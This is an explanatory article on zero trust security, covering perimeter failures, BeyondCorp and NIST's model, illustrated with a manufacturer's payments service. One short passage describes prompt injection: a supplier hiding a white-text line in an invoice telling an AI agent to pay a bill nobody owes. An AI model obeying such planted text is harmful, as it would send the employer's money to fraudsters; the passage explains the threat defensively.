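# Zero trust architecture and per-request authorization for services and AI agents

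## What does it mean to check every request?

Zero trust architecture is an approach to computer security that does not trust a request just because it comes from inside an organization's own network. For each request, a component must decide whether the caller may take that action on that resource at that time. The approach emerged as a replacement for the perimeter model, in which an organization defends the edge of its network and mostly trusts whatever is inside. Engineers first developed it for employees on laptops, then extended it to software services that call one another, and are now trying to adapt it to AI agents.

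### The perimeter model and lateral movement

A company that relies on a perimeter puts a firewall where its network meets the internet. The firewall is a device or program that passes or blocks traffic, mostly according to its source and destination. Employees away from the office connect through a remote-access portal, usually with a password. There are fewer checks behind the firewall, and many file servers and databases accept connections from any machine with an internal address.

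This design was reasonable when a firm's machines all sat in one building. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why it no longer is. A modern organization has branch offices, remote staff and rented cloud servers, so it no longer has a single edge to defend. And once attackers get past the edge, little stops them from going further.

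Security people call that second problem lateral movement. An attacker tricks one employee into opening a malicious attachment and gains control of one laptop. The laptop is rarely valuable, but it has an internal address, so the attacker can use it to look for other machines, collect passwords that people have left on them, log in to the next one and repeat the process until they find something valuable.

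On February 12, 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to break into Change Healthcare, a company that moves claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. They entered through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They then moved laterally through the systems and copied data out. Nine days after the break-in, they launched ransomware, which encrypted the company's systems so that staff could not use them. These dates come from Witty (2024), *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, given to the US Senate by the chief executive of Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. The theft put the data of one in three Americans at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

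Witty's account is the company's own, and it gives no detail on what controls existed behind the portal. The missing multi-factor authentication was a perimeter failure that a better-maintained perimeter would have avoided. But the attackers still needed nine days of movement behind the portal to turn a stolen login into a national outage. Because the company didn't know where they had come in, it cut every connection to Change's data centers, and Witty testified that nothing spread to the rest of the group. This tighter boundary contained the damage, but it also cut off the business inside it.

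### From Jericho to "zero trust"

Criticism of perimeter security predates the term "zero trust". Howells, in *World without frontiers*, traces it to a loose group of corporate security chiefs who began discussing the problem in the summer of 2003. In January 2004 they founded the Jericho Forum in Reading, England, at the offices of The Open Group, a standards body. They coined the word "deperimeterisation" and defined it in a white paper, which TaoSecurity's *The Jericho Forum* (2005) reproduced. Under that definition, organizations should change their technology so that they can collaborate and trade across network boundaries. Perimeters were hindering work with business partners as well as failing to stop attackers.

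In May 2007 the Jericho Forum issued eleven "commandments". It wrote that boundary firewalls might continue to provide basic protection, but that "individual systems and data will need to be capable of protecting themselves", and that every device had to be able to survive on the open internet. When the group dissolved in 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced the closure for The Open Group, declaring the job done and de-perimeterization an established fact. The diagnosis was established by then, but seven years later Rose and colleagues still expected most organizations to use a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defenses.

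The US Department of Defense came to similar ideas through its concern with secrecy. It wanted to join its many separate networks into one, the Global Information Grid, without exposing the traffic. Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009) describes the two designs the department's engineers had to choose between. In a "striped" core, gateways along the route would decrypt each packet, read it and encrypt it again, so an attacker could target any of them. In a "black core", packets would stay encrypted until they reached their destination.

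Encryption alone does not determine who may read what. DoD's *GIG Architectural Vision* (2007) also describes a shift from protecting a perimeter to protecting each transaction. The system would evaluate every request in real time, weighing how far it could trust the user's role against how much protection the information needed in transit. The plan's "users" include software and hardware, so the idea covered machines from early on.

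By 2009 only parts of the black core existed. Defense One lists the obstacles: routers cannot easily give an urgent command call priority when they cannot read the packet's label, and satellite links depend on relays that need to read the same labels. Military branches that had always run their own networks would also have to rely on encryption managed by somebody else. Histories often place the black core before the Jericho Forum, as Rose and colleagues do, but the design paper that the Defense Department cites for the black core dates from October 2005, well after the forum had started.

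The term itself came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), a look back by an association of security professionals, calls that origin generally accepted. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, took aim at an old saying in the trade, that a network should be like an M&M candy, with a hard shell and a soft middle. Firewalls of the day came with one socket labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted". Kindervag wanted both to read "untrusted", and proposed three rules to go with the change:

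1. Secure every connection to a resource, wherever it comes from.
2. Give each user the least access that the job requires, and enforce the limit strictly.
3. Inspect and log all traffic, internal traffic included.

The third rule is hard to reconcile with the black core, because nobody can inspect the contents of a packet that stays encrypted until it arrives. The inspection has to happen at the destination or right in front of it, which is where much of the later design work puts it.

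Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave him access to clients' passwords and subscription codes, and a criminal ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed for the ring kept fetching reports until 2002, when one of the bureaus' customers noticed odd bills. The ring stole about 30,000 identities, and the scheme cost at least $2.7 million.

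The case shows that insiders can be thieves, but it also supports checking more than the code on every request. The system should also check whether the person using the code still has a job that requires it. The laptop apparently used working codes, so a system that only verified the code each time would have allowed every download.

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) announced that Google was doing away with its privileged internal network. Most of the field's standard vocabulary comes from NIST's 2020 guide.

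### One payment under two rules

A manufacturer might run two programs, an invoice service and a payments service that connects to the bank. The invoice service reads suppliers' bills and matches each one to a purchase order. When the two agree, it sends the payments service a request, such as "pay $4,200 to supplier 118."

Under a perimeter rule, the payments service accepts any request from a source address that begins with 10, a range that private networks use. The invoice service has such an address, so the payment goes out. A payment that an attacker requested from a hijacked laptop in the sales department would also go out, because the laptop's address is in the same range.

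A per-request rule requires both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which establishes whether that caller may do what the request describes. A bank teller who inspects a passport is authenticating the customer, but even a genuine passport does not entitle its holder to withdraw money from somebody else's account. The perimeter rule in the example skips authentication and authorizes requests by network address.

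Rose and colleagues treat authentication as a matter of confidence, so authorization can depend on whether the system is sure enough of the caller's identity for that particular request. A password might be enough to view last month's payments but not to make a new one.

The subject of a request is whoever or whatever makes it, here the invoice service, and the resource is what the request is for, here the payments service. The invoice service is also a workload, meaning a running piece of software that calls other software. US government documents use a wider term, non-person entity. NIST's *non-person entity (NPE)* entry covers anything that has a digital identity and acts in cyberspace but is not a human actor, including devices, programs and even organizations. A networked printer, for example, is a non-person entity but not a workload. Usage varies between documents, and NIST's *Glossary*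 for digital identity cautions that many terms in the field have no single consistent definition.

Software can show who it is in several ways. The oldest is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The program typically logs in with a password saved in a file, and anyone who can read the file can copy the password. A certificate is a digital document in which an issuer that both sides trust confirms that a name belongs with a cryptographic key. The program keeps the secret half of the key and uses it to prove that the name is its own, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't impersonate the program. A token is a short piece of data, usually signed and valid for a limited time, that a caller attaches to a request as evidence of identity or permission. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them.

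Two more components check each request. The policy decision point decides whether to allow it, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the request's path, lets it through or blocks it accordingly. Separating them lets a company write its payment rules in one place and enforce them in many.

Zero trust design puts the enforcement point as close to the resource as possible, because a check at the perimeter can't control what happens inside it. Rose and colleagues compare the perimeter to airport security, where everyone passes one checkpoint and then passengers, staff and crew move around the terminal with the same level of trust. In the airport, a zero trust design would mean a checkpoint at the door of each aircraft. For the manufacturer, it means a check directly in front of the payments service.

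Suppose the manufacturer's rule there allows a request only if the caller proves with a certificate that it is the invoice service, the action is a new payment, the supplier is on the approved list, and the amount is no more than $10,000. The two rules then allow different requests.

| Request | Perimeter rule | Per-request rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice service pays an approved supplier $4,200 | Allow | Allow |
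| Hijacked sales laptop pays an approved supplier $4,200 | Allow | Block: wrong caller |
| Invoice service deletes a payment record | Allow | Block: wrong action |
| Invoice service pays an unknown supplier $4,200 | Allow | Block: supplier not approved |
| Invoice service pays an approved supplier $420,000 | Allow | Block: amount too high |
| Invoice service, now on a rented cloud server outside the network, pays an approved supplier $4,200 | Block | Allow |
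| Invoice service pays an approved supplier $9,000 for goods that never arrived | Allow | Allow |

A company with a network perimeter can build a spending limit into its payments software, but the limit has to be the same for every machine on the network unless the software can verify each caller's identity. With verified identities, the company can let the invoice service pay up to $10,000, allow the finance director's approval tool to pay more, and block payments from the sales laptop.

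The last row shows a limit of the method. If a dishonest supplier's bill gets past the matching step, the resulting request is correct in every field, so the rule has no basis for refusing it. Kindervag made a related point about network traffic in 2010: packets cannot establish that a claimed identity is real, let alone what the sender intends. Certificates do much to establish identity, but they do not show intent.

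### When the caller is an AI agent

The manufacturer will later retire the invoice service and give its job to an AI agent, which will handle bills on behalf of an employee in accounts. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool can be any program the model can run, such as a search of the employee's mailbox or a call to the payments service. Unlike the old service, which ran the same instructions on every bill, the agent chooses its next step based on the text it has just read.

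In a prompt injection, someone puts text where an agent will read it to make the agent act against its task. For example, a supplier could add a line in tiny white type at the foot of an invoice, telling the agent to pay a second bill that nobody owes.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. For example, a sandbox might let an agent open an invoice folder and contact a payments service, but reach nothing else.

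Ryan Galluzzo of NIST has suggested that non-human identities may be the next great challenge in the field, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*. He thinks software agents that act for people will need new controls, since a familiar measure like asking for a second proof of identity means something very different for a machine. NIST is looking at whether it can adapt OAuth and OpenID Connect, existing standards for passing permissions and identities between systems, or whether agents need a new framework.

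## How did Google stop trusting its own office network?

Google built BeyondCorp to replace its privileged office network. Employees pass the same checks to reach internal applications whether they are in a Google building or a coffee shop. Google's engineers described the system in six articles between 2014 and 2018, and the published figures on it come from the company itself.

### Why Google changed course

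In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate systems, later known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed a month later that the attack came from China, that the intruders had stolen intellectual property, and that they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said Google created BeyondCorp because of Aurora.

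*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (2019), the first of four company blog posts, gives the engineers' account, which dates the rethink to 2011 and lists everyday problems. Staff working from home or on a phone had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that puts a distant machine on the internal network. Contractors sat in Google's offices but needed only some of its systems. People regularly brought compromised laptops inside the perimeter. Aurora alone could have justified stronger barriers within the network, but these everyday problems better explain why Google wanted to stop basing access on the network at all.

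When Ward and Beyer announced the project in December 2014, most of the company's workflows already qualified to run without the privileged network. Google's 2019 post boils the design down to three principles:

1. The network that people connect from does not determine which services they can reach.
2. Access depends on what Google's systems know about the person and the device.
3. Those systems authenticate, authorize and encrypt every request, and not just the first.

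A VPN typically checks a user at login and then leaves the connection open. Under the third principle, a laptop that becomes unsafe after login can lose its access immediately.

### The inventory and the trust tiers

BeyondCorp starts from a list of machines. Ward and Beyer call a device "managed" if the company bought and actively administers it, and only managed devices may reach corporate applications. Each managed device has its own certificate, which identifies it but does not grant it access.

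Google's 2019 post on tiered access explains that the company at first issued certificates only to devices it already trusted, so a valid certificate was proof of trust. If certificates last a year, a new security requirement can take a year to reach every device. The only way to act against a device that falls short is to revoke its certificate, which cuts it off completely. Once Google separated identity from trust, it could re-evaluate a device as often as it liked and reduce its access without ending it.

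The Device Inventory Service keeps a record of each device. *Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a pipeline that draws on more than 15 sources. Software reports some of the data, such as the operating system version and the date of the last security scan, and staff enter other data by hand, such as the device's owner. By 2016 the service had taken in over 80 terabytes, typically at about three million changes a day. Google reported a fleet of several hundred thousand laptops, workstations and phones in a 2019 post on devices, so that would be very roughly ten changes a day per device.

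A program called the Trust Inferer reads dozens of fields in these records and assigns each device a trust tier. Each resource has a minimum tier, so a device's tier limits what it can reach. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent data from every source. Google began with four tiers but later cut them to three (Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access) because employees could not tell which tier they needed to reach all their systems.

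The access policy is a set of rules, written as code, that define which people and tiers may use which resources. The Access Control Engine, BeyondCorp's policy decision point, applies that policy to each request. Gateways, such as web proxies and remote-login servers, are the policy enforcement points.

### One request and one missing patch

Ward and Beyer's own example is a web application in which engineers review source code. Its owner restricts it to engineers who use a managed device with the highest trust level. Suppose an engineer opens it from a company laptop on airport Wi-Fi:

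1. The application's web address leads to the access proxy, a gateway that anyone on the internet can contact. The laptop presents its certificate, so the proxy knows which device is calling.
2. The proxy does not yet recognize the person, so it redirects the browser to Google's single sign-on system.
3. The engineer logs in with a second proof of identity. The sign-on system issues a short-lived token and sends the browser back to the proxy.
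4. The Access Control Engine checks that the person is in the engineering group, that the device is managed and in good standing, and that both have a sufficient trust level.
5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the application. If any check fails, the proxy refuses it.

The engineer does not have to log in again for each click, but the engine repeats step 4 on every request.

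Suppose the laptop has been in a drawer for a few weeks and missed a noncritical patch. The Trust Inferer can move it down to an intermediate tier, which still opens some business applications. The code review application requires the highest tier, so step 4 fails, even though the engineer, the login and the certificate have not changed. When the engineer installs the patch and the laptop reports it, the Trust Inferer can restore the tier.

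A laptop that is missing a critical patch or has a reported virus may be limited to the services that repair it, and Google can deny a stolen laptop all access. *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) describes a grace period for noncritical patches before users lose access. The Trust Inferer also re-evaluates a device that stops sending updates, so an intruder cannot keep the device's tier just by switching off its reporting software.

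An intruder can pass all of these checks by controlling a laptop that still looks healthy while its owner is signed in. King and colleagues therefore call the devices "the new perimeter", and much of their article is about hardening them.

### Why Google computes tiers in advance

The engine checks every request using a tier that the Trust Inferer has already worked out for the laptop, rather than examining the laptop each time. Osborn and colleagues give several reasons for working out tiers in advance. Gateways need less data and do less work per request, and they all act on the same information. Google can also cut off a device before it makes a request, as it did with devices that might have been exposed to Stagefright, a set of flaws in Android. Engineers can also try a new rule on a small share of the fleet before applying it to the rest.

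Access policy might depend on facts that can't be computed before a request arrives, such as whether the user has just given a second proof of identity or whether the request comes from a block of addresses known to be malicious. Osborn and colleagues consider this a bigger problem than delay in updating the gateways. They were somewhat surprised that delay caused so little trouble, since an update typically reaches the gateways in less than a second. Some data sources can't send updates, however, so the pipeline has to poll them. A change in one of those sources can take several minutes to register, and until then the gateways use the old tier.

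### Coarse rules in the proxy, fine rules in the application

Google put its company-wide access rules in the access proxy, because building device checks into each internal application would have slowed down every team that wanted to launch or change one. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of the rules the proxy enforces: low-tier devices may not submit source code, and a certain group of vendors may use a certain web application. The application itself checks whether a user may modify a particular record, because it has the information about its records.

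This split works only if the application can be sure that a request came through the proxy, so the two authenticate each other over an encrypted connection. The proxy can also use that connection to pass on facts such as the device's trust level, and the application can then show less detail to a less trusted device.

A proxy like this in front of the manufacturer's payments service could block an unpatched laptop, or anyone who does not work in accounts. It would probably not distinguish a $4,200 payment from a $420,000 one, because Google's service owners wrote their proxy rules for sections of a site's web addresses, and a payment amount usually travels in the body of the request. Cittadini and colleagues note that Google could modify the proxy to handle such cases. Without that change, the manufacturer would have to enforce its $10,000 limit in the payments service.

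Central rules are most useful in an emergency. When attackers could exploit a newly found flaw in plugins shipped with Chrome, Google wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated browser to update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. But in its post on tiered access, Google warns that a bug in the trust rules can quickly strip access from good devices, and recommends an alarm for when too many machines change tier at once.

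### Moving the company without stopping work

Google built a new office network with no direct route to its servers and gradually moved employees' machines onto it. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engineers predicted which machines could move. They installed a monitor on employees' computers that compared real traffic with the new network's rules. In one mode, the monitor only logged the traffic that the rules would have blocked, and in the other it blocked that traffic.

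Ward and Beyer report that engineers looked for devices on which more than 99.9% of traffic complied over 30 days, and turned on blocking where the figure was above 99.99%. If a device then ran successfully for another 30 days with blocking on, that was a strong sign it was ready. Users who had problems could switch back to logging. The simulation also found services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running with no clear purpose.

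Once the browser-based applications were behind the proxy, this process moved more than half the fleet within a year. Google had first spent years making every device present a certificate when it joined the office network, and several more before it could use trust tiers to assign devices to networks. Later it reversed the default and put all devices on the restricted network, site by site, unless their users' jobs depended on software that could not yet run there.

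Software like that needed exceptions. Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date, and enforced both automatically, to put the pressure on the people who ran the service. King and colleagues argue that if staff keep renewing an exception, the rule behind it isn't working and should be redesigned. But Google acknowledged in its 2019 post on services that it will probably always need some privileged networking to maintain the network itself and to get in during an outage.

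Bad inventory data was another problem. People mistyped serial numbers when shipments arrived. Repair technicians moved parts between machines, so one record might describe two laptops, and sometimes someone had to physically inspect the machine to correct the record. Serial numbers were not always unique, especially on virtual desktops, where users may choose their own. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. Google audited the whole fleet before the rollout, replaced much of the typing with barcode scanners and digital manifests, and stopped staff from setting up a new computer until its record was correct.

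As exceptions accumulated, explaining to employees why the system had refused them also became harder. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the access proxy served about 12 million refusal pages a day, and that even a seasoned engineer might need several minutes to trace the cause of one. Google built a portal that replays the refused request, queries the systems that contributed to the decision and explains the result in plain language, for instance by naming a group the employee needs to join. A full explanation would also help an attacker, so the portal hides details depending on who is asking and from what device. In extreme cases it only refers the employee to the help desk.

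The disruption seems to have been modest. Peck and colleagues report that the share of tech support issues related to BeyondCorp fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. Osborn and colleagues believe the system substantially improved Google's defenses, but they give no figures for attacks it stopped.

### Programs that call without a browser

BeyondCorp's design assumes a person using a managed device. According to *Beyond Zero* (2026), Google's proposal for a successor, BeyondCorp assumes that humans request access, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust. But programs were also calling Google's internal services all along, and the engineers found a workaround for each kind of program.

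An updater that fetches security patches may run when nobody is logged in, so the access proxy can skip the user check for its requests. Command-line tools often can't complete a browser login or present a certificate. Google kept each computer's key in the operating system's certificate store, where command-line tools and background programs could use it. It also wrote a replacement for cURL, a common tool for fetching web addresses, that could authenticate both the user and the device.

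Peck and colleagues describe a small proxy on the employee's computer for tools that could not add the device's certificate themselves. The tool sends its ordinary request to this proxy, which adds the certificate and passes the request on. SSH, a protocol for remote logins, can verify users but not devices, so Google wrapped SSH traffic inside a web connection to let the access proxy identify the device separately.

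For a few programs that still failed, Google temporarily went back to treating network location as proof of identity. It let their requests through without a certificate if they came from the new office network, because a device had to present a certificate to join that network.

All of these workarounds identify the computer, and some also identify the person using it, but none identifies the program. If a script and a browser on the same laptop present the same certificate and the same user's credentials, the Access Control Engine cannot use them to tell the two apart. That may be acceptable when an employee started the script and is responsible for it. But the manufacturer's invoice service runs on a server with nobody logged in, and the payments service has to know which program is calling as well as which machine it runs on.

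## What does NIST's zero trust model require?

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020, describes a general model, whereas BeyondCorp was one company's system for its own staff. In NIST's model, the caller can be a person or a program that runs with nobody logged in. Rose and colleagues wrote the document for federal agencies, and private companies may follow it voluntarily.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organization treats as compromised. Least privilege means that a caller gets only the access its task requires. The aim is to minimize uncertainty in those decisions, whereas the first draft, from September 2019, aimed to eliminate it. By this definition, a zero trust architecture is an organization's plan for applying these ideas rather than a product it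 can buy.

The model has seven tenets, which the guide presents as an ideal that few organizations will meet in full:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. Callers and resources secure all their communication, on the office network as much as on the internet.
3. The organization grants access to one resource at a time, for one session.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, based on current facts about the caller, its software and its machine.
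5. The organization monitors the condition of its machines and software and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and may happen again during it.
7. The organization collects data on machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

### The four tenets that matter most for software

Under the third tenet, the invoice service needs a separate access decision for each resource, so permission to use the payments service does not give it access to the supplier database.

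The fourth tenet rules out a policy that simply allows the invoice service to call the payments service. The policy should also depend on changing conditions, such as the version of the invoice program, the time of day, the caller's past behavior and reports of active attacks. Network location can be one of them. The second tenet rules out trusting a request because of its location "alone," so a company may still refuse requests from abroad.

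The fifth tenet covers security posture, which is the condition of a machine and its software, including missing patches, known flaws, and signs of tampering. The February 2020 draft called for organizations to keep every device in "the most secure state possible." The final version asks them to monitor and measure each device's posture. An organization may therefore let a server with a missing patch keep working, but it has to know the patch is missing and decide what the server may still do.

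The sixth tenet requires checking a caller before connecting it. In the 2019 draft, this tenet covered only user authentication. The final version covers authentication and authorization for all resources, and the fourth tenet now mentions service identities alongside user accounts. These changes improve the model for software callers, but the guide doesn't explain how a service should prove its identity. NIST later wrote a companion, SP 800-207A, on calls between services.

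### One payment through the model

Rose and colleagues divide the policy decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, by an analyst firm, objects that this split adds nothing to an older standard and can cause confusion. Some products do combine the two. The split is still useful for following a request, such as the invoice service's attempt to pay supplier 118 $4,200:

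1. The request reaches the enforcement point in front of the payments service, which accepts no connections by any other route.
2. The enforcement point contacts the policy administrator over the control plane, a separate channel that ordinary programs cannot reach.
3. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine. The engine runs its "trust algorithm", the procedure that turns the available evidence into a yes or a no, and logs the result.
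4. If the answer is yes, the administrator configures the enforcement point to open a session, and may issue a credential for it. If the answer is no, it has the enforcement point shut the connection.
5. The payment request travels to the payments service. The administrator can later pause the session to check the caller again, or end it after a time limit or a security alert.

The trust algorithm draws on five kinds of input.

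| Input | What it contains | For this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource and details of the requesting software | New payment, from an approved version of the invoice program |
| Subject database | Known callers and their privileges | The invoice service may create payments but not delete them |
| Asset database | The recorded condition of each machine, for comparison with its condition now | The server has all its patches |
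| Resource requirements | Minimum conditions for using the resource | Valid certificate, approved supplier, no more than $10,000 |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of new flaws and attacks | No known attack on the invoice program |

### Checklists, scores and history

The guide does not prescribe a particular algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm, such as the manufacturer's per-request rule, rejects a request if it fails any item on a checklist. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold for the resource.

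Suppose the manufacturer awards 50 points for a valid certificate, 30 for a fully patched server and 20 if there are no threat reports. Making a payment requires 90 points and viewing one requires 60. If the server misses a patch, the invoice service falls to 70 points, so it can view payments but can't make them.

A score lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. That may be reasonable when judging a server's condition, but a well-patched server does not make an unapproved supplier acceptable. The manufacturer would do better to score the caller and its machine, and keep the supplier and the amount as fixed criteria. It should also know how the score is weighted. Rose and colleagues note that the weighting may be a vendor's proprietary algorithm, in which case the manufacturer may struggle to explain a refusal.

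The algorithm can also be singular, which means it evaluates each request alone, or contextual, which means it also considers the caller's recent history. Either version works with a checklist or a score. In the guide's example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and a contextual algorithm might send an alert if the number passes 100.

The invoice service might normally make 40 payments a day. One night, an attacker who controls it sends 300 payments of $9,500 each to an approved supplier who is in on the fraud. Every payment satisfies the checklist, so a singular algorithm approves all 300, a total of $2.85 million. A contextual algorithm could stop the payments once they go well past the usual number.

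Using a caller's history has drawbacks, however. The engine has to keep records on every caller, and the enforcement points have to report what callers do. A busy quarter-end can look like an attack. When a person behaves oddly, the system can ask for another proof of identity, but the invoice service can't respond to a code sent to a phone, so the manufacturer would probably have to hold the payments for an employee to review. A thief who adds one false payment a week may never stand out. Rose and colleagues still prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them.

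### Per request or per session?

The guide is inconsistent about how often access must be checked. Its definition of zero trust refers to "per-request" decisions, but under its third tenet access is granted "on a per-session basis", and a session can include many requests. The guide also says that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", not directly before the session.

The wording of the definition and the third tenet diverged during drafting. In the 2019 draft by Rose and colleagues, the definition did not include "per-request", and the third tenet granted access per connection. Their February 2020 draft added "per-request" to the definition and changed "per-connection" to "per-session" in the tenet. Both drafts accepted a check made "sometime previously". The final text narrows that to "recently" but doesn't say how recent.

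A vendor could therefore cite the third tenet to support a gateway that checks the invoice service at 9:00 and leaves the session open until 17:00. If attackers took over the service at 9:05, they could make payments for almost eight hours without another decision by the policy engine.

Other passages count against that reading. Rose and colleagues warn against assuming that all later requests are valid because the caller logged in once. They also let criteria apply to a single action, such as writing to a record. The sixth tenet lists changes to a resource among the events that may trigger a new authorization, which could include a payment because it changes the company's bank balance. But under that tenet, the organization's own policy determines which events are triggers.

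The most sensible reading is that a session can reuse a caller's proof of identity and the evidence about its machine, even if they are a few minutes old, but authorization should happen again for each action that matters. Google's BeyondCorp already worked this way. Its gateways reused a login and a precomputed device tier but applied the access rules to every request. The manufacturer could let one session cover any number of searches through old payments but require a decision for each new payment. It would also have to set its own limit on the age of the evidence.

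### The implicit trust zone

The guide compares an "implicit trust zone" to an airport boarding area. Everyone there has passed the same checkpoint and is trusted to at least the level it confers, and the checkpoint can't apply further rules to them. Rose and colleagues want this zone to be as small as possible, but some zone always remains behind the last enforcement point.

The zone's size depends on the design. With a gateway directly in front of the payments service, the zone contains only that service. Older systems often can't work with a gateway of their own, so the guide also allows one gateway at the edge of a whole data center, which recreates a perimeter on a smaller scale. The payments service and the supplier database would share a zone, so an attacker who controlled the database would already be past the check.

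Another design runs approved applications in sandboxes on a device, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program on that device. This partly solves the problem of telling apart two programs on the same computer, which BeyondCorp left open. But the company has to maintain and secure every sandboxed application.

### Running both models at once

Organizations with an existing network can rarely build a zero trust network from scratch. They move to zero trust one business process at a time, so the mixture of zero trust and perimeter defenses that Rose and colleagues expect may last indefinitely.

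An organization first needs an inventory of its callers, machines and processes, because the engine will refuse legitimate requests if it lacks enough information about them. The guide suggests starting with a low-risk process and running the new policy in a reporting-only mode, much as Google did when it moved its employees' computers. In this mode, the system allows most requests and logs them for comparison with the policy, but still blocks obviously dangerous ones, such as those that fail multi-factor authentication.

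The manufacturer might move its meeting-room booking system to zero trust first and payments later. That would be prudent for operations, but it would leave the most valuable target under the old rules the longest. Rose and colleagues suggest that attackers may concentrate on processes that have not yet moved.

### How the model can fail

The decision process can also be attacked or misconfigured. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules could, deliberately or by mistake, raise the payment limit from $10,000 to $10 million. An attacker who takes over the policy administrator could open sessions that the engine never approved. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every configuration change, which helps identify who was responsible but may not stop a payment made before anyone notices the change.

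Denial of service is the second danger. No resource can accept a connection without the policy administrator, so an attack on the administrator, a cloud outage or an operator's error could halt the whole company. Running copies of the administrator in several locations reduces the risk.

An attacker with stolen credentials can still do whatever their owner is allowed to do. If the attacker holds the invoice service's key and controls its server, they can pay approved suppliers up to the limit. The model should stop that attacker from moving on to payroll, but it also makes accounts with access to money obvious targets. According to the guide, software agents that administer the system may also be easier to trick or impersonate than people.

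The guide also lists less dramatic problems. Monitoring tools cannot read much of the encrypted traffic, so they have to rely on details such as its source and destination. An attacker who steals stored logs and access policies can use them to identify which accounts are worth compromising. A company that builds on one vendor's proprietary data formats may find it very expensive to switch vendors.

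### How far adopters have got

In 2020, Rose and colleagues judged that the available products were not mature enough for widespread adoption, and that no single product supplied all the parts of a zero trust architecture. NIST then built example systems with 24 collaborators to show that the parts could work together, and described them in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. It lists 19 builds, most of them around commercial policy engines, and the demonstrations include calls between services. These demonstrations are good evidence that organizations can assemble such systems, but they don't measure how many attacks the systems would stop.

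Surveys disagree about how many organizations have fully implemented zero trust. MSP Channel's *Trust in zero trust* reports a 2021 survey for One Identity in which 14% of 1,009 security professionals said they had. In a Microsoft survey that year the figure was 35%, though the same respondents said they had not finished in every area. CIO World Asia's *Fortinet Survey Indicates Gaps in Zero Trust Implementation* (2022) gives 40%. All three sponsors sell security products, and the respondents probably meant different things by "fully implemented". StrongDM, another vendor, advertises a survey in which 81% of organizations have implemented zero trust but still struggle to enforce it. NIST's sixth tenet requires strict enforcement, so an implementation without it hardly meets NIST's model.

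Questions about coverage are more informative. Gartner (2024) reported that 63% of organizations had at least partly implemented a zero trust strategy, but only 16% of respondents expected it to cover three-quarters or more of their systems. Gartner's John Watts told Cybersecurity Dive that a typical strategy covers half or less of an organization's environment and mitigates a quarter or less of its overall risk. These figures fit NIST's expectation that most organizations would mix zero trust with perimeter-based security.

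Progress since then looks slow, at least for zero trust network access products, which connect users to particular applications instead of a whole network. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report* (2026), which HPE sponsored, 82% of organizations called universal use of these products essential, but only 17% had fully implemented it. In the pilot study *Towards Zero Trust Architecture* (2026), respondents from smaller firms frequently named the complexity of managing identities and access as an obstacle, along with concerns about scaling up.

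### What zero trust has prevented

The most impressive figures come from companies that sell zero trust products. Microsoft (2022) promoted a study in which its products cut the risk of a data breach by 50% and returned 92% on the investment. Forrester Consulting conducted the study and, as Microsoft acknowledges, interviewed eight decision-makers who already used the products. Zscaler, another seller, published an analysis by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan of hundreds of thousands of incidents from 2017 to 2023. Marsh McLennan estimated how much of the losses zero trust would have avoided, so the result depends on its assumptions about what would have happened.

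Gregory (2022), writing for IBM, reports that breaches cost nearly $1 million less on average at organizations with zero trust than at those without it. The comparison is between real breaches, but it can't separate the effect of zero trust from the effects of better backups and larger security teams, which organizations that adopt zero trust may also have.

There is little independent research. Menard, Reyes and Bateman (2025), in *Understanding Zero Trust Security Implementations via the MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND Frameworks*, used a public database of 10,262 incidents, nearly all from 2014 onward. The database does not record which victims had adopted zero trust, so they linked incidents to attack techniques, the techniques to defenses against them, and the defenses to zero trust principles. If organizations had adopted those defenses and the defenses worked, the matching techniques should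 appear less often.

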